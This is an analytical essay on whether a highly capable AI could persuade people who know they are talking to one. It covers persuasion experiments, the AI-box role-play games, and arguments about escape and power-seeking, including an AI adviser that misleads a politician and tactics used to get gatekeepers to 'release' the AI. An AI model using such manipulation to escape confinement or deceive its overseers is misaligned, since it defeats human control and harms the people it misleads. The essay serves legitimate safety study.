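# Can a highly capable AI persuade people who know they are talking to it?

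## What the target may know, and what counts as being persuaded

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, today usually a language model, to change what people believe or do. In experiments, chatbots have already shifted political opinions and raised money for charity, and many people expect later systems to persuade far better than any human. Researchers use the term "superpersuasion" for persuasive ability clearly above that of the best humans, but short of the power to make anyone do anything. Some people think a superpersuasive AI could manipulate people only if they did not know what they were dealing with. Others think its advantage would be so large that even people who had been warned and had resolved to refuse would give in.

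An employee gets a message, apparently from a colleague, saying that he has lost his password and asking her to reset it. An AI wrote the message without his knowledge. This is social engineering: getting access, money or information by manipulating people instead of breaking technical defences. In a second case, a woman guards an AI system that can reach the outside world only through her. She knows that it is an AI and that it is trying to get out, and she has promised to refuse. Either person might give way, and a newspaper might report both cases as "AI manipulates human", but only the employee is wrong about who is speaking, and the message may lose its force as soon as someone corrects her.

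### Five conditions

The guard differs from the employee in several respects at once, and five of them can vary separately.

One thing the target may know is that the speaker is an AI. Telling people this is called identity disclosure, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required it of companies whose systems talk directly to people. Persuasion is covert when the target doesn't know, or is wrong about, who or what is speaking. People who aren't told may still know, though. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. Afterwards, 98 to 99 percent of every group, including the group that saw no label, said they had talked to an AI. So an experiment in which participants aren't told what they are talking to may still include hardly anyone who is deceived about it in the way the employee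 is.

A person can also know that she is talking to a chatbot and take it for a neutral source. Intent disclosure means telling her that the chatbot is trying to persuade her, and of what. If she learns this before the attempt starts, she is forewarned. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, one group saw a card before the chat that quoted the bot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. The card roughly halved the bot's effect, while a plain AI label made almost no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a notice depends on what the deployer reports. If a system pursued an aim that its makers had never given it, even an honest deployer might not know about the aim and so could not report it accurately.

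Knowing the exact request helps the target even more. The guard can refuse "let me out" without weighing any argument for it, whereas someone who cannot see where a conversation is heading has to judge every step. Her position is a little artificial. It comes from the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries, by text alone, to get another person, the gatekeeper, to release it. Under the protocol that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published in 2002, the gatekeeper loses only by voluntarily letting the AI go. The gatekeeper does not lose by accepting a blueprint for a dangerous device or granting a limited internet connection, even if a real AI could obviously use either to escape. A real guard would have to recognise and refuse all such requests, and she could not list them in advance.

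A person is precommitted if she has resolved or promised beforehand to refuse a particular request. This is separate from what she knows, since a fully informed person may still have an open mind. Some groups of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew a good deal, but none had precommitted. Participants gave their opinion on a policy that the experimenters had picked for them at random.

The last condition is freedom to leave or to ask someone else. The employee can phone her colleague. Participants in the experiment just described had to complete two rounds of chat before they could go on to the remaining questions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their design therefore misses people who would have declined to chat once they read the notice. Much of a warning's effect in ordinary life may come from people making that choice. The gatekeeper has much less freedom, because Yudkowsky's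 rules oblige her to keep talking until an agreed time is up and forbid her to consult friends.

The table places the main kinds of evidence by these conditions. Its entries describe the typical case.

| Kind of evidence | Knows it is an AI | Knows it wants to persuade | Knows the exact request | Committed to refuse | Free to leave or consult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat experiments without disclosure | Not told, may guess | May infer it | No | No | Can stop after a few turns |
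| Experiments with an AI label | Yes | May infer it | No | No | Can stop after a few turns |
| Experiments that disclose intent | Yes | Yes | Knows the position argued for | No | Can stop after a few turns |
| Psychology of forewarning | Speaker is human | Yes | Varies | In some studies | Varies |
| AI-box role-plays | Yes, within the role-play | Yes | Yes | Yes | Must stay for the agreed time, may not consult |
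| Social engineering | No | No | Sees a request, not its purpose | Sometimes, through workplace rules | Usually both |
| Everyday chatbot users | Yes | Often there is no such aim | No | No | Both |

Only one row has a target who knows everything and made a promise beforehand, and in that row a human plays the AI. No row has such a target facing a system more persuasive than any human, because nobody has a system like that to test.

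Open persuasion need not be honest, either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is harmful persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which the speaker deliberately causes a false belief. On these definitions, an AI can deceive people about more than its identity. The guard knows she is talking to an AI, but it can still lie to her about the world outside, its own design, or what will happen if she refuses. It can also manipulate her without saying anything false, by wearing her down or playing on her guilt. The claim that manipulation needs a hidden speaker is therefore quite strong, because it implies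 that knowing the source is enough to make all these other tactics ineffective.

### Two readings of "easy mode"

The phrase "easy mode," the video game setting in which the player meets the least resistance, fits AI persuasion in two ways.

On one reading, covert persuasion is easier than open persuasion. An AI that passes for a colleague is given a colleague's standing, and its target doesn't resist because she sees no reason to. If so, persuading an employee who thinks the AI is a colleague is little evidence that it could persuade a guard who knows it is an AI.

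The other reading is that even the open case is easy for a capable enough AI. In a short dialogue by Yudkowsky, one speaker does not see how even an AI beyond human level could talk him into releasing it against his will, and the other replies that it "would make you want to let it out". Tuxedage, a pseudonymous player of the game, makes a stronger claim in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* After losing an earlier round, Tuxedage called the task "ridiculously easy", and then reported winning as the AI. If that is right, the task takes no superhuman ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Three AI Pills*, counts the reply "I would simply choose not to be persuaded" among the ways people underrate what greater intelligence could do.

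These readings are compatible. The first is that one task is harder than the other, and the second is that a sufficiently able system would manage both. A chess grandmaster finds it harder to beat a club player after giving away a rook, but may still win. The dispute is over how large the handicap is compared with the advantage. An experiment in which a warning weakens today's chatbots supports the first reading but is little evidence against the second. Stronger evidence against the second would be a finding that the protection holds up as persuaders improve.

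### A moved opinion, a small costly act, a broken resolution

"Persuaded" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

Most experiments measure a change in opinion by checking whether a person agrees more with a statement than she did a quarter of an hour earlier. Some measure a small act that takes effort or money. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions and counted only those who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and completed the form. Akbulut and colleagues asked for two commitments after the chat, one in principle and one of money.

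In the petition experiments, how far people's attitudes moved did not predict how many of them signed. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and found a correlation of 0.05 between how far a combination moved support for the petition and how many extra signatures it produced. A second study, of eight persuasion strategies, found a correlation of 0.18. Neither was distinguishable from zero, though with so few data points the studies could have missed a moderate correlation. The strategies also ranked differently on the two outcomes. Supplying information about the issue was the best of the eight at moving attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, though it still got many.

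Another result from the same experiments is relevant to the guard. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. The AI was getting sympathisers to do something they had not got round to. That effect is real and possibly worrying in politics, but it is very different from getting people to do something they had decided against.

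A target breaks a resolution when they decide before a conversation how they will act in it, then reverse that decision during the conversation. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* is a first-person account of one such reversal. The writer did little to prepare but "played to win" once the game began, and still let out the other player, a housemate typing from another room. Nobody in the petition experiments had resolved beforehand not to sign, so their results can't be used to estimate how often people break such resolutions.

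A guard's opinion can change while her resolution not to release the system holds. If her agreement with "this system should be released" rises from 5 to 20 out of 100 in an hour, that is a large shift by the standards of the experiments, but she still hasn't released it. She might also release it out of exhaustion or pity, without changing her opinion. Averages matter less here too. If any one of many guards can release the system, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one gives way. It also matters little whether the effect lasts, because a release may be impossible to undo the next morning, whereas a change of opinion that fades within months may be gone by election day.

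### How experiments measure a shift

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual procedure. Participants first rated a policy stance on three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers. The participants then had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and answered the same questions again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A randomly chosen control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The study needs this group because answers drift when people see a question twice, even if nobody has argued with them in between.

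The effect is the gap between the groups afterwards, for people who started from the same place:

effect = average rating after a persuasive chat − average rating after a neutral chat

In an invented example, both groups start at 40, and the group that talked to the persuader ends at 54 while the other ends at 41. The persuader's effect is 13 points, not 14, because the other group also rose by one point. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate this effect with a regression that predicts each person's final rating from the first rating, the policy issue, the number of earlier conversations and the type of persuader, with allowances for differences between individuals. They report the term for the type of persuader as the effect. It is an average, so 13 points could mean that everyone moved about 13 points, or that a quarter of the people moved 52 points and the rest didn't move.

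Figures from different studies are often not comparable, because their control groups were treated differently. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so they measured what a conversation adds to slanted reading. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's control group talked to the same persuasive bot as everyone else, but without a notice. That group moved 12.6 points, which is a before-and-after difference with no neutral chat to subtract, and the researchers had chosen the issues because earlier participants had proved persuadable on them. Their design is sound for comparing notices with one another but poor for measuring how persuasive the bot is.

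Percentage points also cause confusion, because they measure different things in different studies. For an opinion, they measure movement along a 0 to 100 scale. For a petition, they measure the share of people who sign, so the 19.7-point rise that Hackenburg and colleagues found in the second petition study means about 20 more signers in every hundred people. In their fundraising experiment, where people could give away any part of a £1 bonus, one point is one penny.

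### What follows for defence

If an AI has to deceive people about what it is in order to persuade them, then proof of identity is a strong defence. Organisations could verify who sends a message, platforms could label bots, and the employee could call her colleague back on a number she already has. If an AI can persuade people who know what it is, these checks may all work and the guard may still open the door. The remaining defences are to limit how much contact people have with the system, or how much any one of them can do after talking to it. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* lists measures for both possibilities, including ways for people to verify that they are talking to humans and limits on how much time they spend interacting with AI.

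Verification leaves people free to use AI as they like, but the other sort of defence has much greater drawbacks. Limiting contact makes a capable AI less useful, because it cannot advise people who aren't allowed to listen to it. Requiring several people to approve an action slows every decision, including the harmless ones. Someone who believes that a warning is enough will see little reason to accept these drawbacks.

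Yudkowsky's rules give one gatekeeper sole power over the decision, so a success under them doesn't show how a group would have fared. He proposed variants to test this. In one, the AI must convince a majority of a committee. In another, it may talk to any member in secret, and that member may report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. He wrote that he did not have time to run them and left them to anyone who wanted to try.

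## Arguments about whether knowing protects against a much more capable persuader

People who disagree about whether the guard can resist persuasion draw on psychology, history and the way companies train AI systems. Several of their arguments are good but apply to someone other than the guard, such as a politician with an AI adviser or the most easily persuaded of a thousand employees.

### Why a guard who knows might still give way

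The oldest argument is that the person guarding the AI can herself be compromised. In Yudkowsky's 2002 dialogue, one speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers, and the other replies, "Humans are not secure." The reasoning is roughly that a resolution is a state of mind, and what a person reads can change her state of mind. A mind that thinks faster and better than any human could find ways of changing it that no human would find, so a text-only terminal is "probably" enough for such a mind to take over a human one.

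The sceptic in the dialogue answers that he can always say no, which is true but doesn't help a guard who has come to want the AI out. He also says he can't imagine anything that would change his mind. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, an essay on attempting very hard problems, Yudkowsky replies that such a person's brain "is running a search that hasn't yet turned up a path".

He is right that a guard's failure to imagine an argument that would convince her proves little, since she would presumably be convinced already if she could think of one. But this doesn't show that such an argument exists. Engineers call software insecure because they keep finding ways in, whereas con artists and cult leaders have persuaded some people and failed with many more. "Not secure" might mean that for every person there are words that would work, or only that some people can be persuaded. If only the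 second is true, a particular guard may not be in danger, because there may be no words that would work on her.

Yudkowsky's essay also quotes a forum user with an easier defence, which is to type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. The rules of the AI-box experiment forbid this, and a guard whose job is to consult the AI could not do it either. Where it is possible, though, it would work even for someone who didn't know what they were talking to.

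Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), gives a reason to expect persuasive ability beyond the human best. Alexander, an essayist, had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He treats charisma as an ordinary skill:

1. People vary in charisma along a bell curve, as they do in running speed, with Bill Clinton and Usain Bolt at the far ends.
2. If a natural limit lay close to the human best, many talented people would bunch up just below it.
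3. Instead, single people stand out, which suggests that the record depends on how many people there are.
4. It would therefore be a strange coincidence if the most charismatic human marked the limit for every possible mind.

The arithmetic of bell curves supports the third step. The best of 8 million people will typically be about 5.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of 8 billion about 6.4, even though human nature is the same in both groups.

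The first step is weaker because nobody can measure charisma the way a stopwatch measures a runner's speed, and fame and high office also depend on luck and timing. Sceptics point out that celebrated politicians usually rose once, in one country, while a chess champion can beat all challengers year after year. In some activities, extra intelligence soon stops helping. For example, a careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against the best computer. If persuading a resolute person is similar, a superintelligence would do no better than a good salesman.

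Alexander's argument also leaves open how much being more persuasive than Clinton would help against the guard. Clinton never won a majority of the popular vote in a presidential election, although he had rivals arguing against him. A system far more persuasive than he was might win over many more undecided people and still fail with someone who had made up her mind. Alexander only "weakly" predicts that superpersuasion is possible. He describes it as perhaps one or a few steps further along a line that runs from an ordinary person, through a really good salesman, to Steve Jobs, and he worries that people will exaggerate this into instant hypnosis and then dismiss it.

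He also thinks that resisting one charmer proves little. Someone who would not have fallen for Jobs would have fallen for somebody else, perhaps a favourite writer they admire for thinking clearly. If nearly everyone is susceptible to some human persuader, but no single persuader can sway nearly everyone, then an AI that had all their skills and could tell which to use would sway most people. It would not need to be better at any one style than the best human.

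A system that mastered many styles of persuasion would reach more people the less the audiences for those styles overlap. Suppose there are 20 styles and each works on a tenth of the population. A system that mastered all 20 would persuade about 88 percent of people if falling for one style were independent of falling for another, but only 10 percent if the same people fell for every style. The true overlap is presumably somewhere in between, but the argument includes no way to estimate it.

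Some of a persuader's influence also comes from who they are. In the comments on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about AI and political power, one reader notes that the cult leader Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games, and expects the same words to have different effects coming from a frightening man, a small child or an AI. Alexander suggests picturing the AI as a video avatar of the most attractive person one has ever seen. That would give it some of this personal influence, though the guard would know that nobody was behind the face. "Falling for" somebody is also a vague standard. An admired writer who changes her readers' views on taxation over several books may not be able to get one of them to break a promise in an afternoon.

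*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would not have to persuade any particular person. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained control of states with only human abilities. An AI could back several ambitious people, drop those who failed and put more effort into those who made progress. If it was patient, it could gain power through them while being only slightly more persuasive than the best humans. The essay names the heads of AI companies as the most obvious people to approach, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased towards what they have helped to make.

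An AI's chance of success depends heavily on how many people it can approach. Suppose each employee with access to the system has a 1 percent chance of being persuaded, independently of the others. An AI that can approach only one of them will almost certainly fail, but one that can approach 300 has a 95 percent chance of persuading at least one.

When people know they are talking to an AI, however, they may report its failed attempts. If it succeeds with 1 percent of people, it should expect about 99 refusals before its first success. If each person who refuses has a one in ten chance of reporting the attempt, the chance that none of the 99 does so is about 3 in 100,000. Knowledge may therefore protect a group far better than it protects any one member, provided that somebody acts on the reports and that the AI can't sound people out with remarks too innocent to report. The AI also needs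 the people it can persuade to be useful to it. Another commenter on the essay imagines talented young engineers and security experts gathering round a likeable AI, but adds that the people they have seen declare love for chatbots were mostly older and mostly women. This is only an impression, and the pattern may not last, but the people easiest to win over may not be those with access.

In all these cases, the AI would do at least as well if people didn't know what it was. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a case in which that knowledge helps the AI. A busy politician has an AI adviser that has repeatedly been right. She once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, the AI leads her to believe that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining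 her. Her chief of staff remarks that the man has hardly been at work, a think-tank report finds that his advice has been poor, and constituents email to demand action on an issue he told her to ignore. The AI is in some way behind all of this. When she asks it for evidence on the other side, it picks out the weakest.

She has no particular reason to examine this claim harder than the many surprising but correct ones before it. She can't check everything, and a politician who tried would fall behind rivals who trusted their AI systems. The essay concludes that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", like distrusting a loyal adviser. It assumes systems that outperform humans at every job a person can do remotely. It does not claim that the AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

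Critics reply that politicians have always depended on biased experts, who tend to exaggerate the threats in their own field, and that democracies have survived this. But a human expert rarely summarises a politician's documents, filters her messages and advises all her colleagues as well. If an AI does all of that, the people she would ask for a second opinion may have got theirs from the same AI. Critics also say that the real problem is the temptation to defer to a very competent adviser, and that "persuasion" is the wrong word for it. They have a point, and it affects what counts as evidence, because a 15-minute argument in an experiment gives little idea of what a year of good advice would do.

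Telling the politician that her adviser is an AI would change nothing, because she already knows, and that is partly why she listens. The essay suggests other defences, such as using AI systems with conflicting goals that can catch one another's lies, and not letting all the copies serving a government share a large memory.

An AI in a box could earn the same sort of standing. Suppose it never asks to be let out, but diagnoses an illness that one visitor's doctors couldn't identify and finds a dangerous fault in the power grid that another visitor runs. Before long the visitors ask for its release, and then so does the guard's employer, although the guard had resolved only to refuse the AI.

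### Why knowing might be enough

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. His claim is hard to dispute, but much of its force comes from the ten-word limit. In 1997, members of the Heaven's Gate group killed themselves together with their leader, some after two decades as followers, and words were largely what led them to it. Caplan's example combines a very short message with a very extreme act, whereas Yudkowsky asked for at least two hours and only wanted to be let out.

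Other sceptics argue more generally that what a mind can achieve depends on what it can find out and do, as well as on how clever it is. A chess computer that could beat anyone in an even game will lose to a mediocre player if it starts with few enough pieces. An AI that has only text can't see the guard's face or follow her home, and it has only what she chooses to type to work out what would persuade her. People's minds may also differ as much as two computers that run different operating systems but have identical screens, and an attack that breaks into one of those computers may fail on the other.

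There must be some length below which intelligence stops helping, since nobody could persuade a guard with a single typed character. A two-hour conversation is far above that limit. At 200 words a minute, it could contain up to 24,000 words, about a quarter of a novel. An assistant that someone uses every day for a year can say far more, and it also learns far more about that person. In the comments on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one reader suggests that an AI might simulate its target and test arguments on the simulation until it found one that worked. The AI would then have rehearsed the conversation thousands of times before talking to the guard. But nobody knows how to build a faithful simulation of a person from a few pages of chat, and a guard who types little gives the AI little information to build one.

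The strongest argument against the idea that an AI could literally take over a mind is that it can reach the guard only through a narrow channel. Researchers with full access to an artificial neural network can construct innocent-looking inputs that make it produce a particular wrong output, and some people wonder whether certain sentences could do this to a brain. But no one has that kind of access to the guard's brain. To set off seizures in rats by activating chosen neurons, researchers first had to make the neurons sensitive to light and then shine light directly on the exposed brain.

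Another objection, unlike these two, depends on what the target knows. It predicts that people will discount whatever they know comes from a machine. Early cinema audiences are supposed to have crouched in their seats when a train came towards them on the screen. Films are far more realistic now, but nobody runs for the exit, because people know they are in a cinema. By the same reasoning, a more capable AI would be no more likely to make the guard forget that she is talking to an AI.

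Audiences who know they are watching actors still cry, however, and the guard might feel sorry for a machine in much the same way. The comparison also fails for factual claims, because the train on the screen is certainly not in the room, but what an AI tells the guard may be true. If it tells her that a dam upstream is about to fail, she can't dismiss the warning merely because an AI gave it. She needs to know whether the AI is honest, and she can't learn that from being told it is an AI.

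An AI is also handicapped by having little to give. Much everyday persuasion is an exchange. A son sends his mother flowers on Mother's Day partly because she would be sad if he didn't, but if a chatbot reproaches him he can close the laptop. An employer can offer money and standing, and a stranger in a bar can offer company. A confined AI can make promises, and Yudkowsky's rules allow it to offer "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain", but the guard can't enforce a promise once she has let it out. The objection doesn't apply to things the AI can hand over in advance, such as a diagnosis or a mathematical proof, which are what the useful adviser supplies. It is also weaker when the AI isn't confined, since it may then control money or have people working for it, and some users already treat a chatbot as company.

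Some sceptics doubt that a superpersuasive AI will ever exist. AI systems have become superhuman most readily at tasks such as chess, where a computer can easily check the result and the system can practise millions of times. Checking whether someone has been persuaded takes a real person and a lot of time, and that person may later change their mind. Practising on other AI systems might only teach an AI to persuade AI systems. A future system could therefore be far better than any human at mathematics and still have rather poor social skills. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that persuading others has helped humans to reproduce for a very long time, so humans are probably much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics.

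Current chatbots already persuade people better than human experts do in text conversations, partly by supplying more information faster, so the lack of feedback has not kept AI below the human level at shifting opinions. Companies also hold enormous records of conversations, including some that end with the user saying the chatbot has convinced them. The argument about feedback is stronger when the aim is to break a resolution, because no developer can train a model on thousands of conversations with resolute guards. Practice at shifting opinions may be a poor substitute, since attitude change hardly predicted whether people signed in the petition experiments.

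*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* responds to a friend who makes the last argument for protection. The friend thinks power works something like an efficient market, in which everyone watches for an advantage and reacts when somebody else finds one. In the friend's view, a computer can be hacked in a moment, but a society that meets a new trick, or just a run of strange events, becomes suspicious and pushes back. The essay again points to the dictators, whose rivals had every reason to stop them but failed, especially in times of crisis. An AI could wait for a crisis or help cause one.

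This kind of adaptation protects later targets because they can learn from what happened to earlier ones. It could be a serious obstacle to an AI that tried to win over a whole population across several years, because people would share their experiences. But it doesn't help the first guard to face such a system, and if the release is irreversible, there may be no second guard to warn. A society also has little to react to when an AI adviser is right nearly all the time and the politician never finds out about the exception.

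### Where the sides disagree

| Argument | Whom it concerns | Length of contact | What the AI has to obtain | Effect of knowing it is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are not secure | Any guard | Hours | A broken resolution | Not enough to protect |
| Bell curve | People in general | Not specified | Not specified | Not considered |
| Combined skills | Most people | Not specified | Admiration and belief | May weaken styles that need a human presence |
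| Chosen target | Whoever is easiest and has power | Years, with many attempts | Help with a plan | Those who refuse may raise the alarm |
| Useful adviser | People who rely on the AI | Months or longer | A false belief and the acts that follow | Can add to trust |
| Caplan's ten words | Caplan | Seconds | A fatal act | Makes no difference |
| Narrow channel | Any target | Strongest when short | Any of these | Makes no difference |
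| Known machine, with little to give | Any target | Any | Any of these | Protects |
| Missing feedback | Any target | Any | Broken resolutions above all | Makes no difference |
| Social adaptation | A whole society | Years | Lasting power | Protects later targets |

Only Yudkowsky's argument implies that a particular person who has resolved to refuse will give in after a few hours, and it depends on an ability that nobody has observed. The chosen-target and useful-adviser arguments require less ability from the AI, but they are about people who never resolved to refuse, or whom the AI was free to pick. Someone could therefore accept both arguments and still expect the guard to keep refusing.

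On the other side, surprisingly few of the arguments depend on people knowing that they are talking to an AI. If the channel is too narrow for an AI to talk people into things, or if the AI never gets the practice, then people who don't know are equally protected. Knowing helps the guard, or those who come after her, only in the known-machine and social-adaptation arguments.

Part of the disagreement is over what "superpersuasion" means. Alexander means human charm taken a few steps further, while Caplan rejects a power to command people, which Alexander never claimed, so both can be right. Others include blackmail, bribery, deception and even drugs. A reader who thinks talk alone could never move her may still agree that these other methods could.

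Disagreement remains about what a resolution is. Yudkowsky sees it as one more state of mind, which a good enough persuader can change as it would change an opinion. A sceptic may see it as a decision not to weigh the arguments at all, in which case their quality hardly matters. But the guard can keep to such a decision only while refusing is safe. If the AI might be telling the truth about the dam, ignoring everything it says could lead to deaths, so she has a good reason to start listening.

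### What OpenAI's safety frameworks track

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities that the company watches for, and the first version included persuasion. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the "Critical" level, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. That standard is close to the extreme meaning of superpersuasion, and it requires an act as well as a change of opinion.

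The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists persuasion neither as one of its three "Tracked Categories" nor as a "Research Category", the label for areas that could pose severe risks but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would address persuasion through other measures, including its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

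Mowshowitz objected that including persuasion had been one of the best things about the first version, and that other companies' similar frameworks did not cover it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a question for society and regulators.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out persuasion, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, includes it under the name "harmful manipulation". It lists this as a key risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI's announcement says the framework covers both assessing and mitigating these risks. The company may bring the two frameworks closer together, since it said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite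 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One is human agency, and the revised text tells models to help users make their own decisions. A model that manipulated its guard would break this rule, but the rule doesn't show whether a model could do so. OpenAI also said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

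## The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky devised the AI-box experiment in response to people who trusted their own resolve. Some of those who expected superhuman AI wanted to keep it on an isolated computer until they were sure it was safe, and he told them that it would talk them into releasing it. One person found it hard to imagine any words that would make them go against something they had "really strongly resolved to believe in advance". Yudkowsky then offered to play the AI in a private chat. The other person could make any resolution beforehand, as firmly as they liked, and he would pay them $10 if they hadn't let him out after at least two hours.

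In July 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to prove wrong the people who thought that nothing a superhuman AI said could convince them against their will. If a person can get out of the box by typing, a far more capable AI presumably can too. This reasoning works only if the gatekeeper is in roughly the same position as a real guard, which most criticism of the game questions. In another message, Yudkowsky wrote that both sides should have a fair chance in ordinary role-playing, but that the experiment would still have given a fair answer if the AI player had turned out to have no chance at all.

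### The rules

The players type to each other in a private chat room for an agreed time, and Yudkowsky recommends at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. Tricking her into typing that she releases it in answer to another question doesn't count. Once the time is up, she can stop and win, but the AI player can still win while she keeps talking.

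Within the story, the AI player may lie, threaten, flatter or play on guilt. He may not use anything outside the story, so he can't offer the gatekeeper real money or threaten her in real life. The only real stake is a sum agreed in advance, which in the original version the AI player pays if he fails.

He also has great power over the facts of the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, he can say that he has handed one over, and both players must treat it as real. If she wants to inspect the AI's source code, he decides what she finds there. If she asks for a week to think, he can announce that the week has passed. But none of this has to sway her. She only has to keep talking, and she may be illogical, drop out of character, or admit that the AI is right and still refuse to let it out.

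Neither player may reveal their conversation unless both agree. When someone asked to see the first conversations, Yudkowsky answered that people would read them and decide that they wouldn't have been convinced. He said that people would find it harder to argue themselves into feeling safe if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper. He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives full control of a computer). He later wrote that he had used no clever trick and had done it "the hard way", and he lost two of his five games. One reader remarked that if he had a general way of making people do things by chat, his institute would have no trouble finding donors.

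Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after his first two games, which required only secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He says that in both games he still followed the rules he later set for the AI player.

### The games

In March 2002, Nathan Russell, the first gatekeeper, let Yudkowsky out. That July, David McFadzean did the same with $20 at stake. McFadzean had known about Russell's defeat and thought it proved nothing about himself. Yudkowsky (2002) then announced both games and the new rules in *AI-Box Experiments* on the mailing list where he had been arguing the point.

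People began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could convince them to let him out of the box. He thought they were curious and not really certain that a superhuman AI would fail, but the money tempted him. He accepted three challenges after checking that the challengers could afford to lose. He won the first and lost the other two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

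The gatekeeper who lost one of these expensive games later said they had intended to be indifferent to the money and had wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. They thought he could not have beaten anyone with a real reason outside the game to win, whether money or reputation. This is one person's opinion, but that person had played against him, and the opinion fits Yudkowsky's two later losses.

The fullest accounts are by Tuxedage, who played the AI five times in 2013 and won twice. The first gatekeeper, MixedNuts, resisted for six hours but found the game emotionally wrecking. MixedNuts said Tuxedage had exploited a weakness MixedNuts knew about but had not expected to matter.

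The next gatekeeper to face Tuxedage, SoundLogic, had won every earlier game in that role. Tuxedage studied SoundLogic's opinions and personality and prepared 30 to 40 approaches, expecting to have time for seven or eight at most. Tuxedage planned to switch between them too quickly for SoundLogic to consider each one carefully. Tuxedage had also changed the rules to require proper replies and full attention. Under Yudkowsky's rules, SoundLogic could have answered every message with a single letter while reading something else. SoundLogic released the AI and lost $40.

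In the next two games, the gatekeepers paid $300 to play and stood to pay $750 if they lost. Tuxedage lost both games, having estimated the chances of winning at 90 and 85 percent. If those estimates had been right and the games independent, the chance of losing both would have been 1.5 percent.

One of them, Alexei, had negotiated a rule change after Tuxedage made the 90 percent estimate. The change let Alexei decide the facts of the story. If Tuxedage argued that thousands of people died every day the AI stayed in its box, Alexei could answer that nobody died in the story's world. He had worried that under the usual rules the AI player could invent a history so reassuring that he would have to release it.

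The other gatekeeper, who remained anonymous, had read Tuxedage's earlier reports. They recognised some of the methods, misled Tuxedage in return, and thought there was a large chance they would have given in if the reports had been less detailed. Every gatekeeper knows what the AI player wants, but this one also knew something about how Tuxedage would try to get it. If that knowledge is why they held out, the secrecy rule leaves most gatekeepers worse prepared than professional guards would be, because an organisation could train its guards on records of earlier attempts.

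By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had reported another win as the AI and a record of three wins and three losses. But one of the three wins was as gatekeeper, when Tuxedage persuaded the AI player, Fjoelsvider, to give up after 80 minutes and stay in the box. Fjoelsvider had proposed the game believing that an AI could easily escape.

In September 2015, a player called pinkgothic published the chat log and an account of winning as the AI. One reader concluded that an AI would hardly need to be superintelligent to get out, because it would be enough for people to accept that it was sentient. Another thought that publishing a log made an escape seem much more plausible than secrecy did.

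In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, the gatekeeper, whom commenters call Datawitch, had planned to break character and, if necessary, to admit that the AI was right but still refuse to release it. The game against a housemate called Ra was meant to last two hours but took about four. Datawitch finally typed that the AI was released, and felt as if the conversation had been a "social marathon". When asked, Datawitch thought the same approach would work a second time, and faster.

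Other gatekeepers seem to have had no trouble. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to someone who found the game uninteresting. In *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, the AI player misled the gatekeeper before the game began by pretending to have put a lot of work into a special computer program for the game, but the gatekeeper still won.

| Date | AI player and gatekeeper | Stakes | Result | What is public |
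|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky, Nathan Russell | $10 | Released | Result and mailing-list messages |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky, David McFadzean | $20 | Released | Result and mailing-list messages |
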